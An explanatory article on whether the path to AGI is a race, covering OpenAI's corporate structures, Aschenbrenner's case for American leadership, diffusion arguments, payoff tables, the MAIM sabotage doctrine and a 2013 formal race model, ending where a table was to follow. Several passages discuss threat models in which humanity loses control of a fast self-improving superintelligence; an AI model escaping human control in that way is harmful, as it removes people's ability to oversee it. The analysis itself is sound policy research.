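# Is the Path to AGI a Race? The Geopolitical and Economic Race Framing and How It Shaped the Early AI Laboratories

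## What it means to call AGI a race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Since the 2010s many founders, investors and officials have described the path to AGI as a race, a contest in which being first matters more than how the work is done. They have cited this race when asking governments for money, opposing regulation and restricting the export of computer chips. Researchers disagree about whether the description is accurate and whether the people who cited the race were motivated by it.

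Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the London laboratory DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI, and Google bought it in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit counterweight to Google. In 2017 China's State Council published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company in 2019 to take investors' money, and released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Musk later sued OpenAI for abandoning its non-profit structure. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, without ruling on the merits, as Goldman reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In September 2026 Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of the rival laboratory Anthropic, called for a slower pace.

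### Where the finish line is

The most widely used definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, systems "generally smarter than humans". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets a much higher bar, requiring AGI to be at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, from mathematics to literature. A system could meet the Charter's definition years before it met this one, so people who agree that there is a race can disagree about whether somebody has already won it. Many experts now expect AGI within a decade, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), while a few maintain that it is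 already here.

A race also needs an end. Countries compete over economic growth, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there is no "GDP race", because no level of GDP ends the contest. The only finish line they find plausible for AI is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Some officials have meant something different by winning. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, wanted a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That contest for market share could go on indefinitely.

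Writers also switch between AGI and superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* had many readers in Washington, named superintelligence as the source of a decisive advantage and two sentences later called the contest "the race to AGI". The link between the two is the expectation that AGI would take over AI research and produce superintelligence soon afterwards. Someone who doubts that step can expect AGI within a few years and still see no decisive advantage in reaching it first.

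### Companies and states

The historian Niall Ferguson argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that there are two races. In the company race, laboratories or firms compete to build AGI first. Ferguson counts about five contestants, perhaps only two and at most a dozen. The state race is between governments, chiefly those of the United States and China.

A race between companies and a race between governments need separate evidence. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese strategy that puts long-term development goals first. If that is right, American companies are racing one another, but the American and Chinese governments are not in the same race. The remedies also differ. A government can set safety rules for every firm on its territory, so that no firm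 loses ground by obeying them. Rendall and colleagues observe that this kind of regulation is much harder to achieve between sovereign states.

The two races reinforce each other. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, already described industry groups competing for a limited pool of researchers and states announcing ambitions for global leadership. Officials who believe in a state race have a reason to help their countries' companies go faster, so a company that wants public money or lighter rules benefits from that belief.

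### Three claims inside the race framing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the advice that a country should race: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it alone gains a decisive strategic advantage; the country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage; and some rival is racing or is likely to start. These assumptions bear on what a government should do. The history of the laboratories also raises the question of how believing in a race affected the people who believed in it. To study that question, we can divide the race framing into three claims: that the prize is decisive, that the parties are racing, and that the belief changed what they did.

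Whether the prize is decisive depends on the technology and how it affects power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes three competing views. Under the "dominance doctrine", the first to build superintelligence will overpower everyone else. Under the "extinction doctrine", humanity loses control of superintelligence, so the winner of the race perishes or loses power along with the losers. Under the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over much human work without overturning the economic and military order, so the winner would gain little more than a commercial advantage.

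Whether the parties are racing depends on how they behave. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say an actor races to AGI if the goal of getting there first mainly drives its actions in AI development. Such an actor will avoid anything that slows its own work and will try to slow its competitors. In 2025 they concluded that no such race was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many leading models had open weights (anyone could download and run them). This is better evidence about states than about companies, because researchers would also change employers freely if firms were bidding against each other for talent.

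The claim about belief is historical. It is true if the belief that rivals were chasing a decisive prize led people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made.

The atomic bomb shows that the three claims need not be true together. *Are you really in a race?* recounts how people pressed for the Manhattan Project and worked on it because they were convinced that they were in an existential race with Nazi Germany, although Germany had decided against a comparable effort. The prize was not decisive in any lasting sense either, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. If the United States and Germany had both hurried to build a bomb purely for the prestige of being first, they would have been racing without believing that the weapon was decisive. And if a bomb could have secured permanent dominance but nobody had thought to build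 one, the prize would have been decisive and the other two claims false.

Errors of this kind can be large. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Alarmists had predicted 200 or more Soviet intercontinental missiles, but there were four, according to The Washington Post's *Decoupling the U.S. from China would backfire*. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) concludes from the nuclear record that fears of a race can be overblown and costly, but that not every sprint for a new military technology is a mistake.

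A government's false belief that another is racing can also become true. If it speeds up in response, the other has a new reason to start racing, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing could be a self-fulfilling prophecy in this way. Any answer to whether the two are racing therefore holds only for a particular date.

### Non-profits, capped profits and public benefit corporations

OpenAI has passed through three legal arrangements, which differ in who may receive money. An American non-profit may charge for its services, run a surplus, pay competitive salaries, borrow, invest and own companies. But it has no owners to whom it can distribute the surplus, and its assets must continue to serve its stated purpose. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. Such donations give the donor no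 share in the non-profit and no right to later profits. A non-profit laboratory can therefore ask for donations, but it can't offer investors a return or engineers stock.

OpenAI devised the capped-profit model for its new company, OpenAI LP, writing that it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, everything above the cap belonged to the original non-profit, and the non-profit's board kept control. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so in TechCrunch's example, a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap took effect. A cap that high matters only if the company becomes extraordinarily valuable, and OpenAI said that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff.

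A public benefit corporation is an established type of for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The legal form does not cap returns. OpenAI moved its business into one in 2025. The non-profit, now a foundation, still oversees the corporation and owns 26 percent of it, while Microsoft owns 27 percent, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*.

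### Cause or justification

People who want money or freedom from regulation can benefit from calling AGI a race, whether or not they believe it is one. From 2017 onwards, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to match it. Transformer retells the episode from the *New Yorker*, and Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* adds that when officials pressed him for a source, Altman answered, "I've heard things." One official who investigated the claim concluded that it was a sales pitch. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that talk of an AGI arms race helps companies across the industry justify aggressive investment, such as the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project, and shape the rules that govern them.

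But a speaker with something to gain may still be sincere. Aschenbrenner warned that the free world's survival was at stake, then started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. The fund manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. He would have had reason to start it whether he believed his warning or was using it as a sales pitch, so we need other evidence to judge his sincerity.

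Timing is the easiest to check. If the belief caused a decision, it must have come first, and the decision should follow some change in what people thought their rivals were doing. If people make the argument only once a regulator gets involved, they are probably using it as a justification. Transformer gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who warned senators about Chinese competitors in 2018 while testifying about the misuse of Facebook users' data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

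Agreement between private and public statements is stronger evidence, but only if the private audience has nothing to give the speaker. Altman's talks with the intelligence officials were private, but he was asking them for money. Even the letters between OpenAI's founders need care, because one of the founders, Musk, was also a donor.

The main rival explanations are the cost of compute (the hardware and processing time that AI systems need) and ordinary profit. OpenAI's capped-profit company is a good test. The reason OpenAI gave in 2019 was that the most dramatic AI systems use the most computing power, so it would have to spend billions on cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. It mentioned a "competitive race" only as something to avoid. Brockman and Sutskever likewise explained the new structure in *The OpenAI Mission* as a way to raise more capital. But Vice's *OpenAI’s mission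 to benefit humanity now includes seeking profit* cited a *Wired* report that OpenAI was trying to compete with corporate groups such as Google DeepMind.

These accounts are compatible. The price of compute explains why a laboratory at the frontier needs billions, but not why OpenAI had to be at the frontier, or why it "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned". A laboratory content to come second could have waited for cheaper chips. The Charter gives a reason: OpenAI held that it had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence over AGI's effects on society. But a start-up with no thought of AGI would also have hurried, to reach customers before its competitors. The strongest evidence would be a choice that sacrificed money or position and made sense only if OpenAI's leaders feared a race. The Charter promises a choice of this sort, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project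 that came close to AGI first and start assisting it. OpenAI gave up little by making this promise, since the large sacrifice would come only if it had to keep it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Strategic arguments and formal models can help assess whether the prize is decisive and what a rational party would do if it were. They can expose an assumption that the conclusion depends on, but they can't establish what anyone actually did. Evidence of that comes from investment figures, publication records and government documents, all of which are ambiguous. Firms spend heavily for ordinary profit and withhold research to protect a product even when they aren't racing, and a government's public plan may leave out its secret ones.

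Private letters and court exhibits give the most direct evidence of motive, but they cover only a few people, and litigants choose which documents to submit. Charters and company structures show what founders were willing to bind themselves to. Later amendments show which of those promises were weakened or dropped, and when, so they help with the test of timing. Surveys measure how widely people hold the belief. An experiment can give two groups the same decision and describe it as a race to only one of them, a comparison that historical records can't provide. Simulation games add rivals who respond to each other's moves, but the players know they are in a game.

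## Arguments for and against AGI as a decisive prize

The belief that AGI is worth racing for rests on an argument older than any of the laboratories. According to this argument, AI could improve AI, so a small lead would widen by itself until one country or company became too powerful for anyone to resist. Each step depends on its own premise, and a reader can accept some of these premises and reject others.

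### How a small lead could become permanent

The case for AGI as a decisive prize starts with a 1965 argument by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", which people now call superintelligence. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

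For this to happen, AI must be able to do nearly all of AI research, and each improvement must speed up research more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. Suppose AI systems take 12 months to double in ability, then 6, then 3. If that pattern continued, they would pass any given level of ability within 24 months. But if the doublings took 12, 18 and 27 months, progress would slow down even though AI was doing all the research.

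Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of AI coding agents is arguably an early stage of such an explosion. They also cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the experts gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. We cannot tell from either point whether each doubling would take less or more time than the last.

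If doubling times do get shorter, the leader's advantage in capability grows even when its lead in time stays the same. If one laboratory follows the same path as another but six months behind, a steady doubling every six months keeps the leader twice as capable. In the accelerating example above, the leader is twice as capable at month 18 and more than eight times as capable just over five months later. This assumes that the follower can't copy, steal or sabotage the leader's work.

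The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the leading project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough for "complete world domination". Whether this happens depends, in his account, on how long the move from human-level AI to superintelligence takes compared with the usual gap between rivals. If it took days, the leading project would probably finish before the next one began, but if it took decades, many projects would go through it at the same time. His conclusion also assumes that the leader can turn its system's intelligence into control over armies and economies before other countries can respond.

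Even a decisive prize gives a country a reason to hurry only if somebody worse would otherwise win it and the country could control what it built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out two further reasons that its supporters give. The first is that AGI could cure diseases and raise living standards, so it is better to have it sooner. The second is that alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as their designers intend, may need the most advanced systems, both to study and to do the research, in which case slowing AI would also slow safety research.

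### Aschenbrenner's case for the United States

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner applied this argument to governments. He imagined billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, making a century of military progress in less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a technological lead can be decisive is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army. The American-led coalition, whose technology he estimated was 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner inferred that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive. He thought a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion were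 fast enough.

He did not think nuclear weapons would protect the country that fell behind. Better sensors could find its submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage its launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each of its missiles.

The Gulf War shows what a technological lead can do once an army has the weapons in the field. The coalition's guided bombs, stealth aircraft and night sights came out of decades of design, procurement and training. To get the same result from a one-year lead in AI, a country would have to invent new weapons, build them in large numbers and learn to use them before its rival caught up. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would do the building. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so its defeat can't support his boldest claim, that superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues cite the political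 scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a deterrent even against superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner also thought the United States could lose its lead. He expected China to compete by outbuilding it and stealing its algorithms. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's version gave only two to three times less performance for the money than Nvidia's. Over the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. American laboratories had better algorithms, an advantage that might soon equal having ten or even a hundred times the computing power, but he considered their security so poor that Chinese spies could steal all of these algorithms.

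This last point weakens his larger claim, because a lead that theft can quickly erase is not decisive, however powerful the technology. Aschenbrenner concluded that the laboratories had to be locked down soon, so his argument is that superintelligence is a decisive prize only for a country that can keep it secret.

He also wanted a lead for safety reasons. A country two years ahead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that it could still control its systems, but a two-month lead would leave no time for such a pause.

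### What a country could gain or lose

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI arrives. The possibility of losing power is easy to overlook because people who argue for racing tend to count only the winner's gains.

Aschenbrenner stresses military research most, but he also describes an economic mechanism. He thought that if AI and robots did all the work, an economy might grow by tens of percent a year, and within a decade the leader's output would far exceed everyone else's. A report by RAND, an American research institute, introduces the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that becomes lasting and self-reinforcing. Such a lead could reinforce itself if, for example, the profits from AI paid for more computing power than any rival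 could afford, and that computing power produced better AI.

A government that wins the race might also gain more control over its own people. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always depended on human enforcers, who can refuse orders, and that powerful AI may remove this dependence. It counts the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI among the greatest threats to a successful transition to it. Anthropic sells AI models and benefits from policies that favour American firms, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. The same risk exists outside China. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in the United States, which would harm Americans even though their country had won the race.

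Other writers doubt that anyone has properly explained the prize. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo describes how general concern about the misuse of AI turned, after 2021 and 2022, into concern that China would reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages". Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks AGI would probably give the country that developed it military advantages. This is a much weaker claim than Bostrom's, because countries often hold military advantages over others that they can't dominate.

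### How long leads last

Supporters of racing often picture a threshold of AI capability that would let the country above it dominate every country below it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead describe capability as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might well dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. If power depends on the size of the gap, being first matters little unless the leader can get far ahead and stay there.

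So far no company has managed this for long. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compared ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two unnamed models. The gap between the best American and the best Chinese model fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model fell from 8 percent to 1.7 percent over the same period. The gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models fell from 11.9 to 5.4 percent in about a year. These ratings measure which answers people like, and two models with similar ratings may differ greatly at hard research problems. The ratings also date from early 2025, so they don't show how far apart the leading models are now.

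A more recent estimate, from The Cipher Brief's 2026 opinion article *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, puts the American lead over China at two to three months. People had once assumed a lead of more than a year. As an estimate from an article that argues against the race, the new figure carries less weight than a measurement would.

Followers have several advantages. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the argument that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so extending the frontier costs more than catching up with it. Followers can also train their models on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation that requires only ordinary paid access, or steal from the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding the best-resourced state attackers. They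 think that reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months.

The United States leads China by much more in hardware than in models. In May 2025 it had about 75 percent of the computing performance in the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent, according to *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations. A Chinese laboratory can produce a model nearly as good as an American one with much less hardware, particularly if it does so a few months later. But once AI systems do the research, computing power determines how many of them a country can run, and America's five-to-one advantage might then matter much more than it does today.

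This is the best reply to the evidence about small gaps. Those gaps come from a period when people still did much of the research. In an intelligence explosion, a gap of three months could become enormous, as in the example of the two laboratories. Aschenbrenner said that a lead of months might be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better algorithms could keep an explosion going even if extra hardware brought diminishing returns. The small gaps are good evidence that no company has a decisive lead now, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after AI took over AI research.

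A country also needs to control its AI to have a decisive advantage, and an intelligence explosion fast enough to leave its rivals behind may be too fast for its own engineers to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the speed needed to create a decisive lead raises the chance that no human will hold it.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

In the four years before the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949, the United States had the kind of lead that proponents of the race argument value. Yet during those years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. It also blockaded West Berlin in June 1948.

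One reason was that in mid-1947 the Americans had only about a dozen bombs and few aircraft that could carry them, far too little to defeat a country the size of the Soviet Union. American leaders were also unwilling to start a war to protect their monopoly, although some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, urged them to threaten one.

The lead was also shorter than they expected. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet weapon closely copied it. In the summer of 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The next lead was shorter. The United States tested its first thermonuclear device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb with thermonuclear fuel nine months later.

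Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion can reasonably reply that AI might help design better AI, whereas owning an atomic bomb did nothing to speed up the Americans' research. We therefore can't use the nuclear case to judge whether a lead in AI would widen. It is more useful for the parts of the argument that don't involve self-improvement. It shows that a state can own a terrifying weapon but have too few of them or be unwilling to use them, and that a rival can save years of work by spying.

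Aschenbrenner uses the same history to support American leadership. He argues that the United States used its nuclear lead to build an international regime against the spread of nuclear weapons, and that it should do the same with superintelligence. The dates don't fit this account well, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 19 years after the American nuclear monopoly ended. The United States also negotiated the treaty with the Soviet Union.

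### Being first or adopting widely

Even if nobody gets a decisive strategic advantage, reaching AGI first might still make a country richer than its rivals. The main argument against this concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy after its invention.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the technologies that change the balance of power are useful almost everywhere, take decades to spread, and most benefit the country that is best at adopting them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, the most innovative industry of the day. But the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy because American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory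 chips and consumer electronics but didn't overtake the United States, which used computers more widely.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply similar reasoning in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, making useful products, and adopting those products. Even though laboratories can invent quickly, people and institutions are slow to adopt what results, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Electric motors did little for factories until owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised work around them, which took decades.

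Armies have to adopt technology too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think it unlikely that any country will quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and robotics has improved too slowly for AI to build them very quickly.

The Cipher Brief applies this argument to the present rivalry, holding that AI has "no single threshold" that gives a decisive advantage and that China is probably ahead in putting AI to use. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has passed 100 million daily users, and developers have built more than 180,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen. China also installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. A country could in principle lose the race to build AGI and still gain more from it than the winner. Brookings' *China is running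 multiple AI races* also describes Chinese developers as racing for other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry. According to CFR, smaller powers such as India, Japan and South Korea also hope that adopting AI widely will matter at least as much as inventing it.

Counts of users and downloads measure popularity rather than productivity. Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading technology through its economy than its record in innovation suggests. His theory explains why adoption matters, but it doesn't establish which country is better at it.

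A stronger reply is that AGI could speed up its own adoption. Electricity spread slowly because factory owners had to wait for engineers who could redesign their buildings, whereas a system that could do any engineer's work could draw up the new designs and train the staff. Aschenbrenner also thought that some advantages would need hardly any adoption. Even before they were widely deployed, the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down an enemy's armed forces by hacking.

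The diffusion argument is strongest for AI that still needs people to find uses for it, as every previous technology has. It is also strong where progress depends on physical things, since factories and power stations take time to build no matter how capable their designer is. It is weakest for software that can act on other software.

### Why racing might defeat the racers

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even if the prize is decisive, a country that cares only about itself should not race for it. They compare the payoffs for two countries that can each race or hold back, and revise those payoffs as the argument proceeds. The table gives one country's payoffs. Because the numbers are illustrative, only their order within each column matters.

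| What happens | The case for racing | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting the decisive prize | After counting the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The case for racing rests on a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, 2 instead of 0 if the rival races), so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Under the final payoffs, racing is no longer always the best choice, because a country whose rival holds back gets 5 by holding back too and only 3 by racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other will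 stay.

In the third column, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Doubts that AGI is a decisive prize are therefore not enough to make restraint the better choice. The countries must also gain something from cooperating that neither can get by racing.

When both countries race, the danger that lowers the payoff comes mainly from haste. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. Tests for dangerous abilities also become less useful, because a warning helps only if the developer is prepared to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue this in response to the claim that safety research needs rapid progress. They accept that researchers learn from advanced systems but think a race would leave too little time to do so. There would be even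 less time for politics, because advances in machine learning don't by themselves produce laws or an agreement between China and the United States.

Matthew Rendall and colleagues group the dangers under three outcomes: the United States could lose the race, it could provoke a war, or everyone could lose control of superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also co-wrote this paper, so it extends their argument and doesn't independently confirm it.

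Rendall and colleagues' most developed addition is their argument about war. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, and secret cyberattacks may already have weakened a side that believes itself strong. Two governments could therefore go to war because each expected to win. A government might also attack to stop its rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this, since politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and it might do so again if it saw a rival's AI improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is a likely place for such a crisis.

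The usual reply to these arguments is that the rival won't stop, so restraint hands it the lead. The table partly supports this reply, since in every column a country whose rival is racing does better by racing too. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the idea that a country can be certain its rival will race regardless. A country can influence its rival's decision, and racing is one of the surest ways to push the rival toward racing. They don't say what a country should do if it were certain.

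Aschenbrenner considered a safety treaty but called the idea "fanciful". Any government that understood AI well enough to want a treaty, he argued, would also understand that falling a few months behind could be permanent. It would be tempted to break the treaty and would expect the other side to feel the same temptation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose to address this problem with verification, backed by penalties such as severe economic sanctions. Training the most advanced models may continue to need large clusters of chips, which inspectors can find. They admit that verification will become harder as better algorithms reduce the hardware needed, and that nobody has yet proposed penalties likely to be strong enough.

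Aschenbrenner, like his critics, thought a tight race would be the most dangerous situation. He wanted the United States to go faster so that it would have time to spare later, but his critics expect that China would speed up in response, leaving no time to spare. Rendall and colleagues add that his plan requires China not to attack while it is losing, and an American government that cares enough about safety to use its lead for it. They find little sign of such concern in the Trump administration. If the American lead is only two or three months, it is already close to the length that Aschenbrenner thought would leave no margin for safety.

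Whether to race then depends on how bad domination by a rival would be compared with human extinction. Suppose racing reduced the chance of domination by 20 percentage points and raised the chance of extinction by five. A country should then race only if it considered extinction less than four times as bad as domination. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and people who think a lost race would mean permanent tyranny will accept more risk than people who think the loser could recover. If the loser could catch up within a few years, as the Soviet Union did, it would be hard to justify any noticeable increase in the risk of extinction.

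### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to stop a race without requiring the racers to trust each other. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

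The case for deterrence assumes that the prize is decisive. If it is, no state can safely let a rival win it, and sabotaging the rival's project costs much less than trying to outpace it. A state could begin with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every major power knows that the others would do this, none has much reason to rush to build superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that without such restraint officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind, as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than Red.

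*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a single contest between the United States and China and also finds that they would sabotage each other, although both would grow richer by cooperating.

The threat of sabotage is a reason to doubt that a lead in AI would last, because a leader that can't protect its data centres can't rely on staying ahead. But as a policy, threatening sabotage could fail in several ways. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that bombing a data centre doesn't destroy the algorithms, and that better algorithms and chips will eventually make very large data centres unnecessary. Deterrence would therefore delay superintelligence without preventing it. It also works only if each government believes that the others take superintelligence seriously enough to attack. Governments disagree about what superintelligence would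 do, and even about whether it is possible, whereas both sides in a nuclear standoff know what a bomb does.

Better security could make matters worse. If AI companies learned to keep out hackers and saboteurs, a government could stop its rival only with missiles, and would have to choose between letting the rival go ahead and attacking a nuclear power. It might also attack a data centre that it wrongly believed held a secret project.

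Supporters of MAIM can reply that a race also carries a risk of nuclear war, so MAIM should be compared with racing rather than with peace. They can also argue that a delay would be useful because it could give governments time to negotiate and researchers time to work on alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept both points and remain undecided on whether to recommend deterrence.

The opposite approach is to make sabotage less useful. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and to develop defences against new weapons that rivals might build with AI. MAIM depends on data centres remaining vulnerable, so a government that protected its own would weaken the deterrent that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on. Frelinger and Mueller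 see a serious danger in countries entering an all-out race because they expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

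## Formal models of a race and of a non-profit that joins it

A payoff table for two countries treats racing as a yes-or-no choice, but a laboratory more often has to decide how much care to give up for a better chance of finishing first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled that decision two years before OpenAI was founded. The paper assumes that the first AI would be extremely powerful, so its model can't establish whether the prize is decisive, only how a race would affect safety if it were. With some extra calculation, the model also shows what could happen when a careful non-profit joins the race.

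### The 2013 model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3, so it loses to a less capable team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4.

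The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. In this example, the AI works with probability 0.2 and causes a disaster with probability 0.8. A disaster gives every team a payoff of 0. A success gives the winner 1 and every other team 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, the amount a team loses if a rival builds the successful AI instead. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

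The number µ sets how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. A team can raise its score by at most 1 by dropping all its precautions. This will rarely change the result if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it will usually decide the race if they range from 0 to 0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Teams might reach it gradually, each lowering its safety a little in response to the others.

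In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. "Racing to the Precipice" describes AI research in 2013 as close to this case, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Since all n teams are in the same position, they choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount d. Its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e if the AI works, which has probability s, so the team gains d × se/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs the team d × 1/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

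se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en) when µ is below en. At higher values of µ, cutting corners gains too little to be worthwhile, so every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

For two bitter rivals (e = 1) with µ = 1, the formula gives a safety level of 1/2 and a 50 percent risk of disaster. Each team has an expected payoff of 1/4, because it wins half the time and its AI works half the time. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 1/2. The two teams are in the same position as the countries in the prisoner's dilemma.

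### Why knowing more raises the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that know everyone's (public information). In the table, Δ is the gap in capability between the best team and the second best. Safety levels are capped at 1, even where a formula gives a higher value.

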